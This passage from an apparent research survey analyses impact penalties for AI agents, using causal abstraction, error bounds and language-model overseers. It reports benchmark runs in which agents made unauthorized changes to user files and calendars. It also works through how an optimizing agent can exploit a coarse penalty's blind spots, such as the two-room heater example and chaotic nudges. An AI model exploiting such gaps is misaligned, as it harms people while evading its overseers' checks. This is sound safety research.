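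One arbitrary number works surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so the damage affects the agent's ability to achieve almost any goal. If so, the result depends on SafeLife's dynamics and may not hold where a harmful act leaves the agent's own options intact. When they derived the number from a random compression instead of a learned one, AUP still cut side effects by 48% in the task with spawners, but helped only slightly in the others.

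These comparisons come closer to checking a map than the earlier proposals did, because the researchers measured the green cells separately from the penalty. Using more numbers to encode the compressed view usually led to more side effects, presumably because the agent had more trouble learning the Q-values. A finer τ discards less detail but makes forecasting harder, so solving the measure problem can make the world-model problem worse. The researchers mostly tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase when training covered a wider range of levels.

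### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work replaces Q-values with scores from language models. Overman and Bayati use a panel of weaker models to score each action that a stronger model is considering. The penalty is

sum over k of | q_k(s, a) − q_k(s, a₀) |

where q_k is the score from overseer k and a₀ is a cautious default action. They also adjust λ automatically, raising it after each violation and lowering it after safe actions. This addresses a worry of Armstrong and Levinstein, who feared that a designer who slowly reduced the weight by hand might go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that is dangerous.

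In one test, the agent played a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with labels for harm, deception and other ethical violations. Five overseers scored actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. With a target violation rate of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the average reward rose from 54.0 to 55.5, well within the noise. With a stricter target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, not much more than the 35.0 earned by always taking the default.

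The default was the action with the fewest violations according to a separate detector, so in this test the method needed a fairly good measure of harm before it could compute any penalty.

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* argues that a method should state where it works, and guarantee its safety, before it first acts in the real world. Overman and Bayati do state a condition for their proof, which assumes that their map gives every action other than the default a penalty above zero. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action beats the default by more than B on the agent's own task score, then a penalty weight of λ = B/κ is enough to prevent harm. With B = 10, λ has to be 5 if κ = 2 and 1,000 if κ = 0.01, and a weight that large would also rule out many harmless actions. If the overseers give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the default,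 its penalty is zero and no λ is large enough.

A direct penalty on a particular harm doesn't require a general measure of impact. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. In situations designed to tempt them, a penalty on such harm reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%.

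In software, a designer may not need to coarse-grain. *Agent-Diff* (2026) runs agents in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar and compares the entire recorded state before and after each task, so it can detect a change to any unrelated file or event. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes that the user has authorized and counts any other change as a side effect, without using a distance or a do-nothing baseline.

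Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs made at least one unauthorized change. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, but this includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. For clear requests, it was 4.1%. The rate also differed widely between models with similar success rates. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

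Even a complete record of the software describes the world outside it only coarsely. A calendar records that a meeting has moved, but not that a customer missed it and cancelled a contract. *Task Success Is Not Enough* accordingly presents its figures as measuring whether agents exceeded their authorization, not how much harm they caused.

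## What an abstraction guarantees about a penalty computed on coarse variables

Most impact penalties need two forecasts, one for the agent's action and one for the baseline. If both come from a macro-model, the conditions of causal abstraction limit how wrong the penalty can be. The papers on abstraction don't discuss penalties, so we derive the results below from their definitions. These results cover only changes in the coarse variables, because the forecasts leave out changes that τ discards.

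### Exact forecasts give an exact penalty

Treat the action i and the baseline i₀ as two allowed micro-interventions. In context u, leaving out the weight λ, let

D = d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), τ(M_L(u, i₀)) )
D̂ = d_H( M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i₀)) )

D is the true macro-change, and D̂ is the computed penalty. If M_H is a τ-abstraction of M_L, both forecasts equal the true coarse outcomes, so D̂ = D in every context.

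The argument doesn't depend on d_H being a distance, so any other function of the two coarse outcomes is also computed correctly, including one that counts only changes for the worse.

An agent that doesn't know the context can average D̂ over macro-contexts. The average is correct if the agent weights each macro-context by the total probability of the micro-contexts that τ_U maps to it.

### Approximate forecasts

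Now suppose that the macro-model has a worst-case abstraction error of α. We can get from its forecast for the action to its forecast for the baseline by going through the two true outcomes. The first step is at most α, the second is D, and the third is at most α, so D̂ ≤ D + 2α. Starting from the true outcomes instead gives D ≤ D̂ + 2α. Together,

|D̂ − D| ≤ 2α

If a model of a reservoir is always within half a metre of the true water level, the change computed from its forecasts can be wrong by a full metre. Suppose the level would be 45 metres without the agent and 47 under the agent's plan, but the model forecasts 45.5 and 46.5. The true change is 2 metres and the computed change is 1. To guarantee that a plan never changes the level by more than 3 metres, the designer would have to reject every plan with a computed change above 2.

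If both forecasts were half a metre too high, the errors would cancel. This is plausible when one fault, such as a badly calibrated gauge, affects both, but the definition doesn't ensure it.

The bound also limits how much errors in the penalty can worsen the agent's choice. Each plan's computed score (reward minus λD̂) is within 2λα of its true score (reward minus λD), so the plan with the best computed score has a true score at most 4λα below the best possible. Raising λ makes the agent more cautious, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the penalty.

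Similar bounds hold for the two more lenient error measures. If the expected error is at most α for both interventions, D̂ differs from D by at most 2α on average. If each forecast has probability at most p of being off by β or more, then the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most 2p, so D̂ differs from D by 2β or more with probability at most 2p.

The delivery van example shows all three versions. Suppose an agent is penalized for changing the delivery time. The baseline is the side road, which always takes 35 minutes, and the agent switches to the main road, which usually takes 30 minutes but takes 90 on one day in ten. The computed penalty is zero every day because the macro-model always predicts 30 minutes, whichever road the van takes. The true change is 5 minutes on nine days out of ten and 55 minutes on the tenth.

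| Version | Error of the macro-model | Limit on the penalty's error | Actual error of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst case | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 55 minutes |
| average | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| tail | 20 minutes or more with probability 0.1 | 40 minutes or more with probability at most 0.2 | 40 minutes or more with probability 0.1 |

Whenever the action and the baseline have the same macro-counterpart, the computed penalty is zero and misses the whole change, even though all the limits hold. The only guarantee is then that the true change is at most 2α.

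The average version also assumes that the agent chooses its action without knowing the context. Suppose there are ten equally likely contexts and ten plans, and each plan's forecast is off by 10 in a different context and correct in the other nine. Each plan then has an expected error of 1. But an agent that observes the context and picks the plan whose forecast is wrong there always faces an error of 10. Optimization can easily produce this pattern, because a plan looks better when the forecast misses its side effects. The worst-case bound still holds for such an agent.

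Méloux and colleagues also average the error over interventions when they test macro-models, which weakens the guarantee further. An action that made up 1% of the test could have an error 100 times the average.

### Matching distributions are not enough

An exact transformation gives the right coarse distribution for each intervention, so a penalty that compares those distributions is also right. A penalty that compares outcomes within a context can be completely wrong, as it was for the alarm model with the missing arrow. A simpler example needs only one fair coin, U. Let A be 1 if the agent presses a button and 0 if it doesn't, and let V record whether a lamp is on:

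micro-model: V = U XOR A
macro-model: V = U

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so in the micro-model pressing the button always reverses the lamp. The map τ leaves A and V unchanged. In both models the lamp is on with probability 1/2, whether or not the agent presses the button, and setting the lamp directly has the same result. The two models therefore agree on every interventional distribution, so the macro-model is an exact transformation of the micro-model. But pressing the button never changes the lamp in the macro-model, even though it does in every context of the micro-model.

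Uniform transformation excludes this macro-model, as it excluded the alarm model without the arrow. The function τ_U would have to map U = 0 to a macro-context in which the button makes a difference, and this macro-model has no such context.

The definition of τ-abstraction also requires agreement in every context, so it too excludes the coin example. However, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* uses the same name for a probabilistic version that compares only distributions, and the example satisfies that version. Anyone relying on a claim of τ-abstraction therefore needs to know which definition it uses.

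If an event has probability p under the action and q under the baseline, the share of contexts in which the action changes whether it happens lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. This range is widest for a fair coin like the lamp, where p = q = 1/2 and it runs from 0 to 1. For a flood with a probability of 1% under both, it runs only from 0 to 2%. So matching distributions give some protection for events that are rare under both the action and the baseline.

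A designer may not need the two models to agree in every context. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim define agreement separately for each causal question. A penalty depends on one set of counterfactual probabilities, those of each pair of coarse outcomes that the action and the baseline would produce in the same context. If the macro-model gives the correct probabilities, the penalty has the right distribution, and so the right average, even if the macro-model is wrong about other interventions.

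Getting easier questions right doesn't establish this. In one of their examples, patients can take two doses of a cancer drug, and half the patients are wealthy. Taking both doses instead of neither changes the outcome for every wealthy patient and for no one else. Of the wealthy patients, 90% recover only with the drug and 10% recover only without it. The macro-model leaves out wealth and records only whether a patient took both doses. It matches the undisturbed data perfectly, but its equations give different answers about what the treatment does:

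| Share of patients who | Micro-model | Macro-model |
|---|---|---|
| recover if untreated | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| recover if treated | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| have a different outcome because of treatment | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| would have recovered only without treatment | 0.05 | 0.015 |

A randomized trial could correct the second row but would leave the last two uncertain. If the recovery rate is 0.1 without treatment and 0.5 with it, the treatment could change the outcome for 40% to 60% of patients and prevent recovery for 0% to 10%.

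### When coarse-graining makes a system random

The equality result assumes that the macro-context determines every coarse outcome. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that this assumption can fail even if the underlying system is deterministic. For example, if X is a whole number from 1 to 100, Y copies X, and we record only whether X is above 40, then Y is random given what we recorded.

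The usual remedy is to add an unobserved variable that determines the rest. But Beckers argues that no real property can be that variable if the values of X are the finest distinctions that exist. The variable would need at least 60 values to distinguish the numbers above 40. It must also combine freely with the recorded variable, so all 60 values would have to be possible when X is 40 or less, where there are only 40 numbers to distinguish.

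Without such a variable, it is unclear what the penalty should be. Suppose the agent presses the button and the lamp is on. The probability that the lamp would have been off if the agent had not pressed the button is 1 if V = U XOR A and 0 if V = U. Beckers proposes that, if the random model is complete, the lamp's outcomes under different actions should be treated as independent, which gives a probability of 1/2.

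Under this proposal, if the model has an arrow from the button to the lamp, pressing the button counts as changing the lamp half the time, even though it has no effect on the lamp's probabilities. An impact penalty on such changes would penalize the agent for redrawing every chance event downstream of its action. Even harmless actions can affect many chance events, so the penalty might fail to distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones, much like a penalty that counts particles.

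Another option is to define coarse counterfactuals through a deterministic micro-model. This requires a probability for each micro-state given its macro-state, and one for each way of carrying out a coarse intervention. Beckers leaves this to future work, partly because many useful concepts, such as "civil war" and "inflation", have no agreed definition in microscopic terms. A designer might want to penalize changes in these variables, but without a τ the guarantees above don't apply to them.

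### Checking the baseline

Both the action and the baseline must be allowed interventions. The empty intervention leaves every equation in place, including the one that determines what the agent does, so it describes the agent behaving as usual. A baseline in which the agent is idle, or nobody switched it on, must therefore be included as an intervention that sets a variable.

An example from Beckers and Halpern shows how a macro-model can be a τ-abstraction only for a list of allowed micro-interventions that leaves out the baseline of doing nothing. In a concrete version, two rooms each have a lamp, and a floodlight lights both rooms. The macro-model records only whether each room is lit. Turning off the floodlight and doing nothing have different effects, but the derived intervention map translates both as "do nothing". The macro-model is a τ-abstraction if every allowed micro-intervention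 turns off the floodlight, which excludes doing nothing.

Suppose both lamps are off, the floodlight is on, and the agent turns it off, so both rooms go dark. A designer who overlooks the restriction and uses the macro-model's "do nothing" as the baseline will compute a penalty of zero, because the macro-model predicts two dark rooms either way.

The two forecasts must also start from the same macro-context. Many simulators draw new random numbers on every run. If a designer simulates the action and the baseline separately, the coin-controlled lamp will differ between the two runs half the time, even if the agent does the same thing in both. Using the same random draws for both runs avoids this.

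### Policies as soft interventions

Most agents follow a policy instead of carrying out one fixed action. For example, an agent might open a reservoir's gate whenever the water is above 48 metres. This policy replaces the gate's equation with a new one, so it is a soft intervention. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* extends τ-abstraction to cover interventions of this kind.

The paper allows a new equation to use only variables that the old equation could use. When writing the original equation for the agent's action, the designer therefore has to include every sensor the agent might consult. If the agent later uses a source of information that this equation left out, its policy is no longer an allowed intervention.

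The paper's first extension requires the two models to agree in every context, as before. This is enough for the equality result on penalties to hold for policies too. But under this extension a policy may have several macro-counterparts. In the paper's example, two whole numbers are never both odd, and the macro-model records only whether each is even. A rule that outputs their sum could translate as "the output is even if both numbers are even" or as "the output is even if both are even or both are odd". Either translation works for a penalty on this rule alone, because the two give different forecasts only if some further intervention makes both numbers odd.

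To remove the ambiguity, the paper proposes a stricter definition, soft abstraction. It requires the equations of the two models to agree for every state we could feed into them, including states that never arise. To translate a policy, we take any micro-state that fits the macro-inputs, apply the policy's equation, and summarize the result with τ. The summary must be the same whichever micro-state we choose.

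Under this definition, the policy's coarse action therefore can't depend on details that τ discards. If the macro-model records only the reservoir's water level, a policy that opens the gate at a certain level can have a macro-counterpart, but one that opens it when the water looks muddy can't.

Soft interventions on the macro-model can also represent hard interventions on part of a group. In the room with two bulbs, taking out bulb 1 had no correct hard counterpart. If the macro-context keeps the state of both switches, it has a soft counterpart, "some bulb is on exactly when switch 2 is on". The paper does the same for a circuit that adds two bits. Forcing the last binary digit of the sum to 1 turns Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂ into Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1. If both inputs are 1, the sum changes from 2 to 3, and if only one input is 1, the sum stays at 1. A penalty computed from the macro-model gets both cases right.

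Treating the whole policy as one intervention also corrects the average bound for the agent that could observe which forecast was wrong. Each of its ten plans has an expected error of 1, but the policy of always choosing the plan with the wrong forecast has an expected error of 10. If that policy is an allowed intervention, the macro-model's expected error is at least 10.

### Published measures of harm

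An arXiv search found no papers that combine causal abstraction with measures of harm or side effects, though a single search could easily miss work that uses other terms. Some of the researchers who developed the theory of abstraction have also written about harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by whether an event, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome, and by how that outcome's utility compares with a default utility. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares the counterfactual outcomes of an action and a default action, much as an impact penalty does.

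Improvements count as impact but not as harm. In the cancer example, a penalty on any change in recovery would count the 50% of patients whose outcome depends on the treatment. A measure of harm with no treatment as the default would count only the 5% who recover if untreated but not if treated. If harm is a function of the two coarse outcomes, a τ-abstraction also gives the right amount of harm in every context.

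More complex definitions require the macro-model to be right about more interventions. Halpern's definition of actual causation, for example, also depends on what would have happened with other variables held at their actual values. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern left for future work how to apply actual causation across models, for instance when a low-level event causes a high-level one.

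*Counterfactual harm* also defines path-specific harm, which counts only the harm an action does along chosen causal routes. For example, a drug might harm a patient directly or by raising their blood pressure. If τ omits the blood pressure variable, the macro-model may still give the right total harm, but it can't separate the two routes.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that adding up each person's expected harm can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers, and discusses alternatives from decision theory. To use one of these, a designer has to keep enough information about individuals in the macro-model. If τ records only the total number of people who are ill, making one person ill while curing another leaves the macro-state unchanged.

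## Fine-grained consequences that a coarse penalty misses, and conditions that would catch them

Any τ that merges states the agent can choose between can let the agent do harm without being penalized. A count of ill people is one example.

### Changes that cost nothing

A fibre is the set of all micro-states that τ sends to one macro-state. Suppose that in some context u, the action i and the baseline i₀ lead to different micro-states in the same fibre. The distance from any point to itself is zero, so

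D = d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), τ(M_L(u, i₀)) ) = 0

and the penalty λD is zero for every λ. If M_H is a τ-abstraction, the computed penalty D̂ equals D, so it is zero too. Better forecasts, a different distance or a larger λ make no difference.

Suppose a designer wants to guarantee that if the penalty is at most p, the micro-change is at most g(p). Then g(0) must be at least the largest distance between two micro-states that τ maps to the same macro-state and that allowed interventions can produce in the same context. So a zero penalty guarantees zero micro-change only if no two distinct micro-states meet both conditions.

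The averaging model shows how large these free changes can be. Take the matrix

A = [[1, 2, 0], [1, 0, 2]]

Its columns all sum to 2, so the macro-model over the two means is exact. We can think of W as the settings of three units that heat (positive) or cool (negative), and Z as how many degrees warmer two rooms are than the air outside. Unit 1 serves both rooms, unit 2 only the first and unit 3 only the second. With W = (1, 1, 1), both rooms are 3 degrees warmer than outside. Now turn unit 2 up by t and unit 3 down by t:

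W = (1, 1 + t, 1 − t)
Z = (1 + 2(1 + t), 1 + 2(1 − t)) = (3 + 2t, 3 − 2t)

The mean of W is still 1 and the mean of Z is still 3, whatever t is. At t = 10, one room is 23 degrees warmer than outside and the other is 17 degrees colder. Noise doesn't change this, because the action and the baseline share a context.

Suppose the agent earns a point for every degree in the first room. It could turn up all three units, but that changes the means and incurs a penalty. Raising t by 1 earns 2 points without a penalty. A larger λ discourages the agent from changing the means but does not limit t, so it pushes the agent towards the changes that τ discards.

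This model also satisfies the abstract invariance condition as Xia and Bareinboim define it. The condition compares downstream results only after applying τ to them, so room temperatures of (23, −17) and (3, 3) count as the same effect.

Here the designer can repair τ by also keeping the difference W₂ − W₃ and both room temperatures, because

Z₁ = 3 · mean of W + (W₂ − W₃)
Z₂ = 3 · mean of W − (W₂ − W₃)

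Two numbers now summarize the three units. The agent can still make changes of the form W = (1 − 2s, 1 + s, 1 + s) without penalty, but these don't affect either room. This τ is good enough if people care only about the rooms, but not if they also care about the units wearing out.

### Variables and times that τ drops

The agent has the most freedom over variables that τ ignores altogether. Rubenstein and colleagues use their result on deleting variables to justify ignoring everything downstream of the variables of interest. This is sensible for forecasting, but the consequences people care about most, such as illness and death, often come at the end of a causal chain. A model of a factory's output can be exact without including illness the factory causes in a nearby village, so long as the villagers' health doesn't affect the factory.

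τ can also drop moments in time. In the example of the two shops, it keeps only the long-run prices. Suppose both prices have settled at 6 and an agent sets the first shop's price to 1,006 for one day. The second shop charges 506 the next day, the first charges 256 the day after, and the excess keeps halving. Both prices return to 6, so the penalty is zero, although customers have paid far too much for a week. The equilibrium theorem assumes that disturbances die away, which is also why a τ that keeps only the equilibrium can't register them.

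### Actions with no macro-counterpart

The equilibrium theorem's list of interventions includes only prices held permanently, so a price set for one day is not on it. Such lists matter more for agents than for scientists, because a scientist can decide not to study unlisted interventions, but an agent may still carry them out.

The lists can leave out nearly all interventions. In the election, there are 3³³ ways to fix some, all or none of the 33 votes in group 1, but only 2³³ + 1 of them, about one in 650,000, have a macro-counterpart.

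If an agent bribes one voter and that action has no counterpart in the macro-model, the designer could treat the bribe as having no effect, but one changed vote can turn a 49–50 defeat into a 50–49 victory. The designer could instead forbid every action without a counterpart, which would also rule out most harmless actions. Running the micro-model and applying τ to the result would give the correct macro-change, but the macro-model was meant to avoid that calculation.

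Sometimes an upper bound is easy to compute. If voters don't influence one another, bribing k of them changes the group totals by at most k altogether. The agent can therefore be penalized for a change of k, with an extra penalty for changing the winner whenever k votes could do so. This works because each vote changes a total only slightly. It would not work for a macro-variable that one small change can completely alter, such as whether a password is correct.

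### Rare errors and agents that find them

When an agent searches for the best plan, a small average error in its values does not rule out a very bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a finite model where people assign each state of the world a value from 0 to 1, with no state reaching 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. If β is large enough to allow even one wrong state, some set of values meets this guarantee and still leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst state.

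Their example is a railway junction with two switches, giving four settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The agent values three settings correctly and gives the collision a perfect score. With 20 switches and about a million settings, one wrong value would still be enough to cause a collision. In a continuous world, no error rate above zero is small enough to rule this out, because the agent can overvalue the worst state within a region small enough to stay under any such limit.

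These theorems show that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say their spike is not particularly natural. But the theorems are relevant to penalties, because a penalty that misses the side effects of just one plan in a million fails if that plan has the highest computed score.

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the agent optimizes, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of actions instead of taking the best one. If forecasts are wrong for a fraction β of all actions, the forecast for a random pick from the top q is wrong with probability at most β/q, even if every wrong forecast is in the top group. With β = 1 in 100,000 and q = 1%, this is 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer therefore makes an average error rate useful again, but it produces worse plans. The bound is reliable only to the extent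 that the designer measured β on a representative set of actions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more systematic gap, in which the designer leaves whole attributes out of the robot's goal. Their model assumes that:

- people's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute, and the robot's goal is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes;
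- a resource constraint limits the feasible states, and raising any attribute uses up some of the resource;
- each attribute has a minimum value;
- the robot keeps optimizing the same goal, and nobody corrects it.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources for an attribute the goal includes.

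This isn't always bad for people, so the main theorem also requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

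One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and can't fall below 0. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 and the others fall to 0. Utility drops from 20 to about 14.1.

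An impact penalty could prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitably defined goal increases only when utility does. But a penalty on coarse variables achieves this only if τ includes the omitted attributes. Someone who forgot community well-being when writing the goal could easily forget it again when choosing τ.

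They also consider a designer who can keep revising the goal. At each step, the designer includes in the goal only the attributes for which a unit of resource adds the most and the least utility, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the constraint, this reaches the best feasible state. But the designer must know about every attribute, including those that are hard to measure.

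### Small differences that grow

Some differences are too small to matter today but become large later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes the butterfly effect using two worlds that are identical except that one has a butterfly flapping its wings in Argentina. Three weeks later, a tornado hits Texas in the world with the butterfly but not in the other.

If a difference doubles every day and starts at a billionth of the smallest size that τ can register, it appears in the macro-state after about 30 days, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about 10 days. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that even unlimited intelligence could not make some predictions reliable.

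Chaos causes opposite problems for the two kinds of penalty. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger affects the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different person is born. If τ records who is alive, a penalty that compares outcomes within a context will eventually be enormous for every action, much like a penalty on particles. Naiff and Goel therefore propose counting only predictable effects. Lifting a finger doesn't change anyone's forecast of who will be born, so it would incur no penalty.

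But a penalty on predictable effects depends on which model makes the predictions. If the agent plans with the same model that computes the penalty, it can't aim for effects that the model can't forecast. If the agent's model is better, the agent might find a small nudge that reliably diverts a storm, while the penalty's model attributes the storm's path to chance. The penalty's forecasts therefore need to be at least as good as the agent's.

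### Bounding harm instead of change

A designer who can't limit every micro-change may still be able to limit harm. Let h(v) be the amount of harm in micro-state v, and suppose that a function H of the macro-state approximates it:

|h(v) − H(τ(v))| ≤ ε for every micro-state v that can arise
|H(x) − H(y)| ≤ L · d_H(x, y) for all macro-states x and y

Here ε limits how much harm depends on details that τ discards, and L is the steepest rate at which harm changes with the macro-state. Let v be the outcome of the action and v₀ the outcome of the baseline in the same context. Replacing h by H at each end introduces an error of at most ε, and H itself differs by at most L · D between the two outcomes. Since D is at most D̂ + 2α, where α is the worst-case abstraction error,

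|h(v) − h(v₀)| ≤ L(D̂ + 2α) + 2ε

For example, suppose each metre of water in a reservoir changes flood damage by at most $2 million, details such as floating debris change it by up to $0.5 million either way, and forecasts of the water level are always within half a metre of the true level. A plan with a computed change of 1 metre in the water level can then add at most 2 × (1 + 1) + 1 = $5 million of damage.

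We can also work out what λ does. Suppose the agent is always free to choose the baseline, and no plan earns more than B above it in task reward. The agent will never accept a penalty λD̂ greater than B, because the baseline would then score higher. Its plan therefore adds at most

L(B/λ + 2α) + 2ε

to the harm. Raising λ shrinks only the first term. However large λ is, 2Lα remains because of forecast errors and 2ε because of discarded detail.

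ε must be at least half the largest difference in harm within a fibre, because H assigns one number to the whole fibre. In the cholesterol example, a medium total can mean a heart-disease risk of 0.1 or 0.8, so ε is at least 0.35. The bound is therefore at least 0.7 even with perfect forecasts and a zero penalty, and the cheap menu raised the patient's risk by exactly that amount. In the two-room example, no finite ε is large enough if harm grows in proportion to the temperature difference.

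This also suggests that the designer can test τ by searching for two plans that lead to the same macro-state but very different amounts of harm. If the search finds such a pair, ε is at least half the difference in harm. If it finds none, this is only weak evidence that ε is small, unless the search covered every plan.

Sudden harms need separate treatment. If flood damage jumps from zero to $10 million when the water reaches 50 metres, a function H that follows the jump has no finite L. A smoother H must be wrong by at least $5 million near the jump, which makes 2ε at least $10 million, as large as the jump itself. Adding a macro-variable that records whether the water has reached 50 metres solves this, although forecasts of that variable will sometimes be wrong when the level is close to 50.

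### Making the fibres small

The harm bound covers only the harms in h. A designer could try to cover harms nobody has thought of by limiting the micro-change itself, choosing τ so that every fibre is small. If no two states in a fibre are more than δ apart, a macro-change of zero means a micro-change of at most δ.

For other macro-changes, nearby macro-states must also come from nearby micro-states. If the micro-change is always at most K · D + δ for some constant K, then it is at most K(D̂ + 2α) + δ. Rounding a reading down to a multiple of ten meets this condition with K = 1 and δ = 10. Giving each micro-state its own serial number makes the fibres as small as possible, but K may have to be huge, because consecutive numbers can belong to states that are far apart.

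Small fibres conflict with having few variables. Suppose that a micro-state consists of n real numbers and that the agent can reach any point in a ball of radius r. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous summary that uses fewer than n numbers gives the same value to some pair of opposite points on the ball's surface. These points are 2r apart, the largest distance possible within the ball. Averages, totals and most other familiar summaries are continuous, so they can't reduce the number of variables and also keep the fibres small. Rounding avoids the theorem because it isn't continuous, but it keeps all n variables, and ten variables with 100 levels each give 10²⁰ macro-states.

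The theorem assumes that the agent can reach the whole ball, which the designer may be able to prevent. In the fan-heated room from *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, the average temperature nearly determines the temperature at every desk. If the agent can adjust the thermostat but can't switch off the fan or bring in another heater, the states it can reach with a given average are all similar. Restricting what an agent can physically do may therefore be a better way to get small fibres than adding variables to τ.

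### Merging states with similar futures

Researchers in reinforcement learning also merge states to simplify problems, and one of their tools for deciding which states to merge is the bisimulation metric. It defines the distance between two states s and t by

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W( P(s, a), P(t, a) ) ]

R is the immediate reward for action a, P is the distribution over next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W is the smallest average distance d that can be achieved by pairing next states from the two distributions. The formula defines d in terms of itself, but if rewards are bounded, we can solve for d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly.

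Two states are close under this metric only if every action gives them similar rewards now and leads to states that are also close. By induction on the number of steps, the expected discounted total reward from any fixed sequence of actions differs by at most d(s, t) between starting states s and t. If we merge only states within ε of each other, we lose little information about future rewards.

This is close to what a designer needs, because it considers later effects as well as present ones. But the result depends on the choice of R. If R is the agent's task reward, the metric merges the states that an impact penalty should separate, because side effects are usually changes that the task reward ignores. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room gets the same reward whether the vase behind it is intact or broken, so the distance between those states is zero.

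Replacing R with a measure of harm avoids this. Two patients with the same total cholesterol but heart-disease risks of 0.1 and 0.8 would then be at least 0.7 apart. The designer could also use several measures and take the largest distance. With a few measures, the metric still merges states that differ only in ways that no measure covers. If the designer includes every possible reward function, at least one function separates any two different states, so the metric merges none of them.

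Like an exact transformation, the metric compares distributions, so it can miss the same consequences. In the example of the button and the coin-controlled lamp, it can merge the states with and without the button press if nobody has seen the coin.

### What stays relevant at a distance

All these methods require a decision about which details matter, but perhaps the world makes most of that decision for us. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes abstraction as summarizing the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. In causal terms, if f(x) is the summary of a part X, then

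P(far away | set X to x) = P(far away | set X to x′) whenever f(x) = f(x′)

For example, a cup of tea warms the air across the room by an amount that depends on how much heat the cup gives off, not on the positions of its molecules. The cup's influence passes through the air in between, where random collisions wipe out most of the detail about those positions but conserve the total energy.

If most of the world works like this, a fairly short list of summaries could capture nearly all distant consequences. Wentworth treats this as an empirical claim and argues that science couldn't work as it does unless something similar were often true. Under the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, most human concepts are also summaries of this kind, and many kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones. A designer could then name a variable such as "water level" and expect a capable agent to have nearly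 the same concept.

The argument is plausible for stars and cups of tea, but it is weaker as a defence against side effects because many harms are local. Locking someone in a room for an hour may leave no trace a year later on the other side of the world, but it still matters to that person. An animal can suffer and die in a forest without any lasting effect on anything far away. A summary of what is relevant at a distance can leave out both harms.

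In chaotic systems, small details affect distant events. Noise makes the effect unpredictable, so the probabilities of distant outcomes stay the same even though the outcomes themselves change. The equation above compares only probabilities, so it misses this change.

An agent may also choose an arrangement that would almost never occur by chance. Random collisions spread heat through a room, but an agent with its own heaters can keep one corner hot. People also build systems to preserve small details. A computer copies single bits across the world without error, and a ballot box preserves one voter's choice until the count. A summary of such a system has to include those details, and which ones matter can depend on the rest of the system. For example, a program may use a third value to determine which of two stored values it reads.

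### Deciding which differences matter

A usable penalty has to ignore most micro-differences, and it can't limit the ones it ignores. The formal definitions of abstraction don't settle which differences to ignore, because they take τ as given. Beckers and Halpern write that what counts as an inessential difference is partly subjective and may depend on the application. For an impact penalty, whoever chooses τ makes that judgment, and they may not be the person who suffers the consequences.

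The harm bound does show that this person doesn't need to know everything about human values. Suppose the distance d_H is a weighted sum of the changes in the macro-variables, with weight w_k on variable k. If harm changes by at most ℓ_k per unit of variable k, then L is at most the largest of the ratios ℓ_k/w_k. Giving a variable a tenth of the weight it should have therefore makes L at most ten times larger, which weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it.

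Wrong weights in a goal can be much more damaging. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it weighs these differently than its owners do, its best plan may be to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as possible. They prove that an outcome like this is possible whenever people place a low value on some feasible state in which one attribute can't improve without another getting worse.

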